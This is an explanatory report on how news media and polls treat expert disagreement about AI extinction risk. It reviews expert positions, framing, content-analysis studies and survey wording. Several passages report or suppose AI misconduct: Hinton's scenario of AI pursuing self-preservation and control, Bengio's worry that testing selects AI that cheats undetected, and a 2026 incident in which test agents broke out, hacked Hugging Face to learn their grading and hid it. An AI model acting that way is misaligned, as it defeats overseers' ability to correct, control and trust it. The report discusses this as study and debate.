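# Reporting AI Extinction Risk: Public Opinion, Media Framing and the Fair Treatment of Expert Disagreement

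## What the experts disagree about and how the dispute reached the news

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of every human being. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about it for decades, mostly among themselves, until the debate became public in 2023. In September 2026 it made headlines in several countries. Some founders of modern AI research think the danger is serious and close, while others with equal credentials call it science fiction. Another group of critics thinks that discussing the risk is itself harmful, because it draws attention away from damage that AI companies are doing now. Very few readers will work through the technical case, so most depend on reporters to tell them who thinks what, and why.

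### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

Reporters often use the terms extinction risk, existential risk and catastrophic risk interchangeably. Extinction risk, the narrowest, is the risk that everyone dies. Existential risk is wider. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) apply the term to any threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential. That includes extinction, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and a future in which advanced AI systems permanently disempower people. Catastrophic risk is the chance of a disaster that humanity would survive. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

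Loss of control, another common phrase, means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. If permanent, it is an existential catastrophe, but it differs from extinction because people could go on living under it.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), a story on the news site Semafor, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." Christiano may well expect deaths to follow, but his words describe a loss of control, which people could survive, while the headline refers to extinction. The same mistake happens with numbers when a researcher's 10 percent estimate for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, is read as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies.

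### The argument for high risk

People who think the risk is high differ in detail, but most of them accept something like this chain:

1. Developers build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.
2. The goals these systems pursue turn out to differ from what their developers wanted. ("Goal" here means whatever outcome a system's behaviour steers towards. It implies nothing about feelings.)
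3. Developers fail to notice the difference, or notice and cannot fix it.
4. People lose control of the systems.
5. Everyone dies, or survivors permanently lose any say over their future.

No step in the argument requires the AI to be malicious. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. A moderately intelligent AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the most effective method is to get rid of people. Hinton concedes that a really smart AI would realise nobody meant that. The worry remains, though, because an AI also works out subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help with whatever task it has. One is to stay in operation, since it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Another is to take control, Hinton says, "because that's the way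 to get stuff done."

Every step in the chain has to happen, so people who disagree only moderately about each one can reach very different estimates of the overall probability. For illustration, if someone gives each of five steps an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 3 percent. Disaster could also come about in other ways. Grey and Segerie treat deliberate misuse, such as engineering a pathogen with AI's help, as a separate category, so a sceptic who refutes a step in the chain above still has to address misuse.

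### Those who think the risk is high

Hinton's basic reason is that humans have no experience with anything smarter than themselves. In September 2026 the BBC asked him whether the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was above 10 percent. He answered that 10 percent was not unreasonable and that the risk was extremely hard to estimate, according to 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In November he told Kennedy (2026) that companies are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind, as reported in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*.

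Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has the best argument for step 3, the failure to notice or fix bad goals. Developers test a system, penalise the misbehaviour they catch and release the version that passes. According to 董, Bengio wrote in September 2026 that this process may reward and select AI that cheats without getting caught. If so, passing the tests is weak evidence that a system is safe. Bengio also thinks that current systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to do serious harm, and that longer-term planning would make matters worse. He was still giving strong warnings in late November, when CBS News published an interview with him under the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

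Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, are far more pessimistic. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, and so cannot choose what the systems end up pursuing. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) listed the summer's cases of AI agents escaping their test environments among the year's main events. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. A phrase like "experts warn" covers both this view and Hinton's much lower "not unreasonable" 10 percent.

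### Those who think it low, or the scenario confused

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and now head of the company AMI Labs, rejects an early step in the chain. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said gradual progress would give engineers time to make AI safe, as they did with jet aircraft. He also said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. The point about gradual progress is the stronger of the two, because it does not depend on what AI could do in October 2026. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, goes further than LeCun. In an interview with the French newspaper *Libération*, he called superintelligence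 a science-fiction term and said that no step in Hinton's reasoning towards it is credible (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. Reporters can easily mistake this for the view that AI is trivial or all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

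They mainly dispute steps 3 and 4. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, expect that people can keep control of more capable systems if companies and governments invest enough in doing so. They point out that misbehaving agents were caught while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI would improve in fields such as cybersecurity. This faster progress weakens any argument that depends on having plenty of time.

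Step 5 has its own critics. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written after the 2023 extinction statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause human extinction but call this extremely unlikely. They argue that AI systems need people to mine metals, run power plants and build chips. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and keep people alive, at least until machines had taken over the entire supply chain. That would take a long time, and people could intervene at each stage, which they call a checkpoint. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that a system might manipulate people into doing the building for it, but they offer only better public education and anti-manipulation software in response, which is a weak answer. Checkpoints also work only if someone with the authority to halt the process is willing to do so.

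Some sceptics dispute the predicted date of extinction more than the steps said to lead to it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is causing harm and poses many real risks, but denies that it will wipe out humanity by 2030.

### Those who think the subject misdirects attention

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, objects to the words people use to make the argument. In a 2026 WIRED interview excerpted by Moskovitz (2026), she asks whether a bridge can decide to collapse. When a bridge falls down, investigators ask who built it so badly. Saying that a model "went rogue," she argues, moves the blame from the builder to the product. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) summarises her wider charge that company leaders advertise their systems as superintelligent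 while lobbying to regulate themselves, and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture," in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it.

The linguist Emily Bender made a similar accusation in 2023, tweeting that "AI bros" shout about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. She has not moderated her position since. In August 2026 she promoted a newsletter on leaving the "uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to "AI", a term she puts in quotation marks (Bender, 2026).

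Richards and colleagues argue more generally that making extinction a global priority must draw legislation and attention away from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers, because legislators pass only so many laws in a year and attention, like money, is limited. This is partly a claim about audiences, and researchers have since tested it on them.

An executive can exploit a real danger, so proving a motive would not settle how large the risk is. The sceptics also disagree about the motive. Gebru sees the executives' warnings as marketing, while LeCun called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. A reporter who summarises both views as "critics say it's hype" leaves out this disagreement.

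### From a philosophy book to the front page

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought most of the five-step argument to general readers in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument remained a specialist concern until ChatGPT made AI familiar. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Bengio and Elon Musk.

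Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research group, released a deliberately brief statement, one sentence long. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. CJR's *Q&A* (2023), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, explains that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The statement gives no probability or date, so it could be signed both by people who saw a 1 percent chance of extinction this century and by people who expected it within ten years. A news story that cites the signatures as proof of a shared forecast therefore reads too much into them.

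A CNN media newsletter complained that most newsrooms had run the statement as just another headline, and compared this to coverage of Covid-19 before the shutdowns.

In July 2026 reporters covered a break-in by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing hundreds of them when they got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Hinton stressed that the agents had worked together and hidden what they did from researchers. LeCun told Forlini that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly designed test environments. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that OpenAI had neglected known protections, but said old security methods would not be enough for future agents. The experts largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the incident was evidence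 for step 3 or for ordinary negligence, though it could be evidence for both.

The resignation of an Anthropic researcher in September then brought the word "extinction" into general news. By 19 September the public radio programme *On the Media* was covering the argument as a media story, in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. Jordan deplored the coverage but could see why it happened. He asked Cerf how a journalist could avoid writing about something when all the others were writing about it.

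### Framing and false balance

A frame is the storyline a writer uses to tell readers what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. Two American magazines published opposite frames on the same day, 14 September 2026. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the problem is data centres and AI weapons, and that apocalyptic talk helps executives who are getting rich. Futrelle (2026) argues in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that the problem is the technology's destructive power, and concludes from recent events that we should be afraid and regulate aggressively. Even if both writers get every fact right, their readers can come away with different ideas of what happened that summer. Reporters cannot avoid frames, because they cannot report everything, but they can notice which frame they have adopted in a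 story and who it came from.

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. Climate coverage is the standard example, because for years reporters gave a few contrarians as much space as the great majority of climate scientists. With AI it is harder to say when the error has occurred. The news outlet Zeteo ran one essay from "each side", first *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) and then one by the tech critic Paris Marx. Whether that pairing was fair depends on how expert opinion is spread, which surveys can partly establish. Overstating agreement is the opposite error and just as easy to commit. 董's article has a headline about the "AI godfathers" speaking out, and quotes Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun. A for-and-against format also leaves out anyone whose view is a matter of degree. In *AI researchers debate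 what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, expecting a debate, and found that they agreed on a lot. They differed mainly on the chance that a burst of rapid progress produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Both thought even the lower figure called for a serious plan.

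## How news coverage has framed AI risk

The two magazine essays of September 2026 frame AI risk in opposite ways, but they don't show how often readers see either frame. Press critics disagree about whether coverage is too alarmed or not alarmed enough, and anyone can find a few stories to support either view. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a technology policy think tank, describes a stage of "Rising Panic" in which journalists "cannot help but pile in with well-rewarded clickbait coverage." CNN's media newsletter complained in the same year of too little alarm.

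Content analysis, in which researchers classify a large number of articles by the same written rules, offers better evidence. For coverage up to the end of 2024, these studies give little support to the charge that reporting was generally alarmist. Reporters wrote mostly about AI's uses, its effects on business and its present faults, and extinction was a minor theme. Someone who takes the risk seriously could fairly call that complacent. But the studies stop well before the events of 2026, and there are good reasons not to assume that later coverage follows the same pattern.

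### How a content analysis works

Researchers first define the sample by choosing outlets, dates and search terms. They then write a codebook, a list of categories with rules for applying them, and train coders to use it. Before the main coding begins, several of them classify the same articles separately so that the researchers can check whether the coders agree.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. The researchers searched for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents between 14 November 2020 and 17 November 2022. They left out the abbreviation "AI" because it returned too many irrelevant results, such as authors' initials. The search found 2,594 articles. Coders discarded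 those that mentioned AI without telling a story about it, such as events listings, which left 1,588.

Eleven coders then looked for six frames, and could record several in one article.

| Frame | What the story is about |
|---|---|
| Boon and bane | AI as a cure-all and the start of a new age, or as an apocalyptic technology that might overrule people and even cause extinction |
| Progress | Practical help in everyday life, or concrete dangers such as misuse and loss of privacy |
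| Economic consequences | Growth and efficiency, or job losses and falling behind other countries |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty | What nobody yet understands about AI, and what it does badly |
| Ethics and morality | Right and wrong in the use of AI, including bias |
| Public accountability | Regulation, responsibility and teaching people digital skills |

Raw agreement between coders is flattering, because two people will sometimes match by luck. Researchers therefore use a corrected score:

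(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. In the version Zai and colleagues used, chance agreement is one divided by the number of options. For example, if coders choose among ten options and agree 73 percent of the time, the score is (0.73 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or 0.70. Zai and colleagues got 0.70 for frames, on a test set of 110 articles. That is respectable, but it means trained people still read a fair number of passages differently. Even perfect agreement would show only that coders apply the rules alike. The rules could still combine things that a reader would want to keep separate, as "boon and bane" does with extinction and a vaguer sense that AI is creepy.

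Hand coding is slow, so many researchers use software. Zai and colleagues used both methods on the same articles. One program sorted the vocabulary into 100 topics and labeled each topic's tone as positive, negative or neutral. Two of the researchers then matched the topics to the six frames. The two methods produced similar results for subject matter. The progress frame was the most common in both, at 35.5 percent by hand and 29.6 percent by software.

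Within the progress and economic frames, human coders found mostly favourable positions on AI, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software's method, which scores combinations of words without regard to what the passage means. For example, an article about AI that detects tumours early will be full of words like "cancer" and "death", though it is good news about AI. A second program, which searched for names, counted politicians as about a third of the voices in the debate. The human coders put them at 3 percent, because most of the politicians were not speaking about AI. If a study finds gloomy coverage using software alone, it is worth checking whether anyone read a sample of the articles.

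### Coverage before ChatGPT

After progress, the most common frame in the hand coding was scientific and technical uncertainty, at 16 percent, followed by economic consequences at 13.1 percent. Ethics was the least common of the six frames. These eight newspapers mostly described AI as useful and sometimes reported that it did not always work.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found much the same in the American quality press. They studied 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, with agreement scores mostly above 0.80. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent.

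That lead for benefits owes a lot to one newspaper:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 58% |

The *Journal* supplied nearly half the sample. Weighting each newspaper equally gives averages of about 42 percent for benefits and 40 percent for costs. So the claim that the press was positive about AI partly reflects how much the business press wrote.

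More than half of the 208 articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, while only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Five mentioned mass unemployment, a common topic in the 2010s. Disappointment with AI was more common than hype, and the word "superintelligence" usually appeared when someone was criticising it. A *Washington Post* column from June 2022 was one of the exceptions, suggesting that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern." But the typical critical article complained that AI worked badly, whereas the argument for extinction risk depends on AI eventually working very well.

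Vicsek and colleagues regard this as sober journalism, and for reporting on the products of 2021 it probably was. They also see a drawback in the focus on the present, which they found in about 90 percent of the articles. Readers who hear only about the clumsiness of current systems may assume that future ones will be much the same. Accurate coverage can therefore still leave readers badly prepared for later developments such as ChatGPT, which came out five months after the sample ended.

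### How often existential risk came up

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, come closest to measuring how news coverage has framed AI risk. They collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, including almost two years of coverage after ChatGPT's release. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify articles that described effects of AI, summarise each harmful effect in a sentence, and sort the summaries into categories. Of 42,853 articles, 16,312 named at least one harm.

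| Category of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (including job losses and political manipulation) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (including privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (including overreliance and effects on mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (including abusive and violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

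Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories of harm and accounted for 7.2 percent of the articles that name a harm. A reporter could easily misquote that figure as a share of all AI news. It amounts to roughly 1,180 articles, or about 3 percent of everything the researchers collected. The share for extinction alone must be lower, since the category also includes loss of control that leads to war, and AI systems whose aims conflict with human interests.

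The figure is also rough because GPT-4o made many classification errors. Two of the researchers classified 1,060 of the summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97. Measured against their answers, GPT-4o averaged 0.60 out of 1 on a standard measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Allaham and colleagues therefore kept only the six of their twelve categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the cases. Even in some of those, more than a third of the summaries it included did not belong there, according to the human coders. Missed cases make a category look too small and false alarms make it look too big, so the errors partly cancel. Existential risk was clearly a minority theme, but its exact share is uncertain.

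The sample also leaves out most of the paywalled press. The researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they had selected. Outlets that charge readers may well cover AI differently from those that depend on clicks, and the accusation of clickbait applies more to the latter.

### National and political differences

Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, where it appeared in about 9 percent of articles that named a harm, compared with 6.7 percent in North America. Africa had the lowest share. Worldwide, it appeared in 9.1 percent of such articles from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated as having a strong right-wing bias and 6.8 percent from those rated as having a strong left-wing bias, a small gap for such a rough measure. Outlets rated least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk. The share for right-biased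 outlets in Oceania was much higher, at 23.1 percent, but it comes from very few articles.

A companion paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looks more closely at six countries. It used the same news database and the same period, so it is not independent confirmation. However, it used different categories, from a repository of AI risks at MIT, and GPT-4o performed far better with them, scoring 0.90 on a test of 300 harms. The sample contains 12,385 articles that name a harm.

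| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | AI safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 18.4% |

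The Israeli and South African figures mostly reflect the coverage of one publication in each country. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71 percent of the Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* supplied 72 percent of the South African ones. The figures are therefore weak evidence about national character or politics, and Israel's high figure for AI safety may not reflect a society preoccupied with security. The American and British figures come from much better samples.

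The study has no separate category for extinction, which it counts under safety, failures and limitations, together with chatbots that are merely unreliable. Within that category, Allaham and colleagues noticed that left-biased American outlets tended to write about weak products, such as a ChatGPT with no moral compass and easily broken guardrails, while right-biased outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, including AI that might wipe out humankind or escape human control. This difference is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers give examples but no percentages, and the sample includes only about 460 articles from right-biased American outlets, most of them from five websites, including *Hot Air*, *NewsBusters* and the *Daily Caller*. The finding does not show that conservatives in general were reading about extinction while liberals were not.

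The study is more useful as a warning that articles counted under the same topic can have almost nothing in common in how they frame it. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1 percent of the right-biased articles and 24.9 percent of the left-biased ones, but the two sides were making different complaints. Right-biased outlets objected that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots were skewed against conservatives. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. The higher figure for right-biased outlets therefore doesn't show that they cared more about discrimination against minorities.

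### Looking for a moral panic

Sociologists define a moral panic as a short burst of intense public hostility towards a group or thing, out of proportion to the threat it poses. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT had set one off in the Netherlands. They analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from eleven news outlets, published between January and October 2023, and repeatedly surveyed a panel of Dutch people over the same months.

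If a panic was under way, attention to ChatGPT should have grown, the coverage should have credited it with larger effects on society, and the tone should have become more negative. To measure tone, the researchers used software to classify each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, negative or neither. They then scored each article by subtracting the share of those sentences that were negative from the share that were positive. The software agreed fairly well with a human coder on 100 test sentences, with an agreement score of 0.78.

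Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a moral panic in Dutch news or among the people they surveyed, although the public learned about ChatGPT quickly. The study period included the open letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement that May, either of which could have set off a panic. The study is good evidence against a panic about ChatGPT but weaker evidence against one about AI extinction, because the search missed articles about extinction that didn't name ChatGPT. Articles that did name it could also have been positive about the product while quoting terrifying predictions about its successors.

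For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) ran word-counting software over a longer series of 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The emotional tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, while language about the future became more hopeful, especially in centrist outlets. The release of ChatGPT had no reliable overall effect on either measure in the month that followed. The earlier caution about software applies fully here, but the result is plausible, because a reporter can be tired of AI's present failures and still expect great things from it. A single scale from alarmist to complacent cannot represent that combination. Paluch also left out opinion pieces, where much of the talk about the end of the world is likely to appear.

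### Why the findings seem to conflict

Much of the conflict disappears when the samples are compared by date. Zai and colleagues stopped collecting less than two weeks before ChatGPT came out, and Vicsek and colleagues stopped some months earlier. Although the papers appeared in 2025 and 2026, neither shows how the press covers AI now. Vicsek and colleagues suspect that stories of catastrophe became more common after ChatGPT. They also report that early research on that period is split, with some studies finding more emphasis on risk and another finding that positive coverage still dominated.

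Vicsek and colleagues counted all articles mainly about AI, including good news, whereas both international studies calculated their shares only from articles that name a harm. Treating the international figures as shares of all AI coverage makes the press look far gloomier than it was.

In the six-country study, the business outlets *Forbes*, *Fortune*, *Business Insider* and CNBC together supplied 30 percent of the American articles. Their reporters cover funding rounds, products and share prices every day, and Vicsek and colleagues found that articles quoting company sources were more favourable. These business stories will lower any measure of how often coverage mentions existential risk, but they may have little effect on what people outside the business world think of when they hear about AI.

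This matters because nearly all of these studies count each article once, however many people read it. Only the Dutch researchers linked coverage to what individuals said about their own news use. If 93 routine articles got 1,000 readers each and seven alarming ones got 50,000 each, the alarming stories would make up 7 percent of the articles but 79 percent of the reading. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio could be much less dramatic, but people who complain about alarmism are usually complaining about what readers see, and counting articles doesn't measure that. Averages over long periods can also hide short bursts of coverage. A theme that takes up 7 percent of coverage over 34 months may be almost absent for most of them and then fill the front pages for two weeks.

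Even with perfect data on readership, people would still disagree about values and evidence. "Alarmist" means more alarming than the facts justify, so using the word involves a judgment about the facts. Someone as worried as Hinton could think the 7.2 percent was negligently low, while someone as dismissive as Jordan could think all of the roughly 1,180 articles were unwarranted. Content analysis can measure how much coverage there was, but how much there should have been depends on the state of expert opinion and on the arguments.

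None of these studies includes articles published after December 2024, so they cannot show whether coverage of the Hugging Face break-in or the September 2026 resignation was alarmist. A newsroom could make a modest start by studying its own coverage. It would need a fixed list of dates and search terms, a page of written rules for separating extinction from other harms, and two people who code the same stories independently. Adding readership figures for each story, which most publishers already have, would fill the largest gap in the academic work.

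## What the public believes and how coverage changes it

Studies of news content can't show what readers believe, so reporters turn to polls, but polls on AI and extinction appear to contradict one another. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a survey by an American magazine, found that 27 percent of voters in early June 2026 thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that September, found that 73 percent of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. The two polls asked different questions, one about likelihood and the other about concern, so they don't show that fear almost tripled over the summer. Pollsters who repeat the same question find much smaller changes.

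Experimental studies are a better guide to how coverage affects people. The largest set of experiments found that extinction headlines make readers think an AI catastrophe is somewhat more possible, but don't reliably make them worry less about AI's present harms.

### How wording moves the figure

Three more national polls gave results between those two. YouGov (2026) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth." Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked how likely each of five predictions was to "come true at some point in the future," including "AI will destroy humanity." The London firm Public First, polling for *Politico*, asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

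| Poll | Dates and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | Whether AI will destroy humanity at some point | 53% very or somewhat likely |
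| *Politico*, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, national sample of adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the polls measured. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival." Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can honestly be very concerned, because concern depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it seems. The Argument counted only voters who called extinction likely, which is a much stronger claim.

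*Politico*'s 63 percent includes 26 percent who called the risk of humanity's destruction moderate, along with 20 percent who called it significant and 17 percent who called destruction almost certain. These words have no numbers attached, so one person's moderate risk may be 2 percent and another's 40. A reporter could accurately write that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk or that 37 percent saw at least a significant one, and readers would get quite different impressions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further than either, although the poll figures in the article concern risk, not fear. When YouGov asked in April how people felt about advances in AI, 23 percent ticked "scared" and 54 percent ticked "cautious."

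The Yahoo poll seems to have given people no way to say they didn't know. Its "likely" and "unlikely" answers add up to 100 percent, although other questions in the same survey had a "not sure" option. In YouGov's April poll, 18 percent were not sure how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Excluding them would raise the concerned share from 45 to 54 percent.

The Yahoo answers are also hard to reconcile. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence," and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of people must have called both predictions likely. One question earlier, 47 percent had said that AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, fewer than the 53 percent who thought AI would probably destroy it. Some respondents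 may have reasoned that AI could kill people without being more intelligent than they are, but a simpler explanation is that many had never thought about the matter and agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

Yahoo's 53 percent is harder to reconcile with The Argument's 27 percent, because both polls asked about likelihood. "Destroy humanity" may suggest the ruin of civilisation, which some people would survive, whereas extinction would leave no survivors. The samples also differ, since one covers all adults and the other only registered voters. To find out which difference matters, a pollster would have to give each wording to a random half of the same sample. The Yahoo survey did this with a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House, but not with AI.

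According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from 18 September 2026, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from one death to human extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which of two dangers concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. So widespread worry about AI doesn't mean that most people have the experts' loss-of-control argument in mind.

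### Agreement, worry and priority

In all of these polls, the pollster brought up the danger first. Far fewer people name AI when they have to choose what matters most. Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll listed it as one of their top two issues.

The magazine also reported that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent of voters who thought extinction likely and did rank it, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, 5 or 6 percent ranked it. Given the rounding in these figures, voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue, which is strange if they held that belief firmly. Still, the magazine's headline goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care," because someone with only two choices might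 care about AI but pick health care and the cost of living.

In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The next year, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

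More people are very concerned about nearer problems with AI than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18 percent were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63 percent for deepfakes, 57 percent for a decline in human oversight of decisions and 45 percent for the replacement of jobs. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. About 70 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race.

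Yet when YouGov asked in a separate survey about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, only 41 percent were concerned. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so if people had answered consistently, the figure would have been around 70 percent or more. The surveys come from different dates, but the gap most likely exists because people worry more about a danger when it is named. This is a reason for caution about any poll that names AI.

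*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), finds few signs of conviction in what people do. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The post also points out that Gallup's March 2026 survey of 16 national worries did not include AI. This second point is weak because Gallup chose the list, and people couldn't rate a worry that wasn't on it.

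People may support AI regulation without believing that AI could cause human extinction. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

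### Before and after September 2026

Only a pollster who asked the same question before and after the September 2026 coverage can show that it changed opinion. YouGov's question about the end of the human race comes closest. Its first poll had 20,810 respondents, and the later ones had far fewer. YouGov (2025) published two of the results below, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported another.

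| When | Very or somewhat concerned | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (first poll) | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
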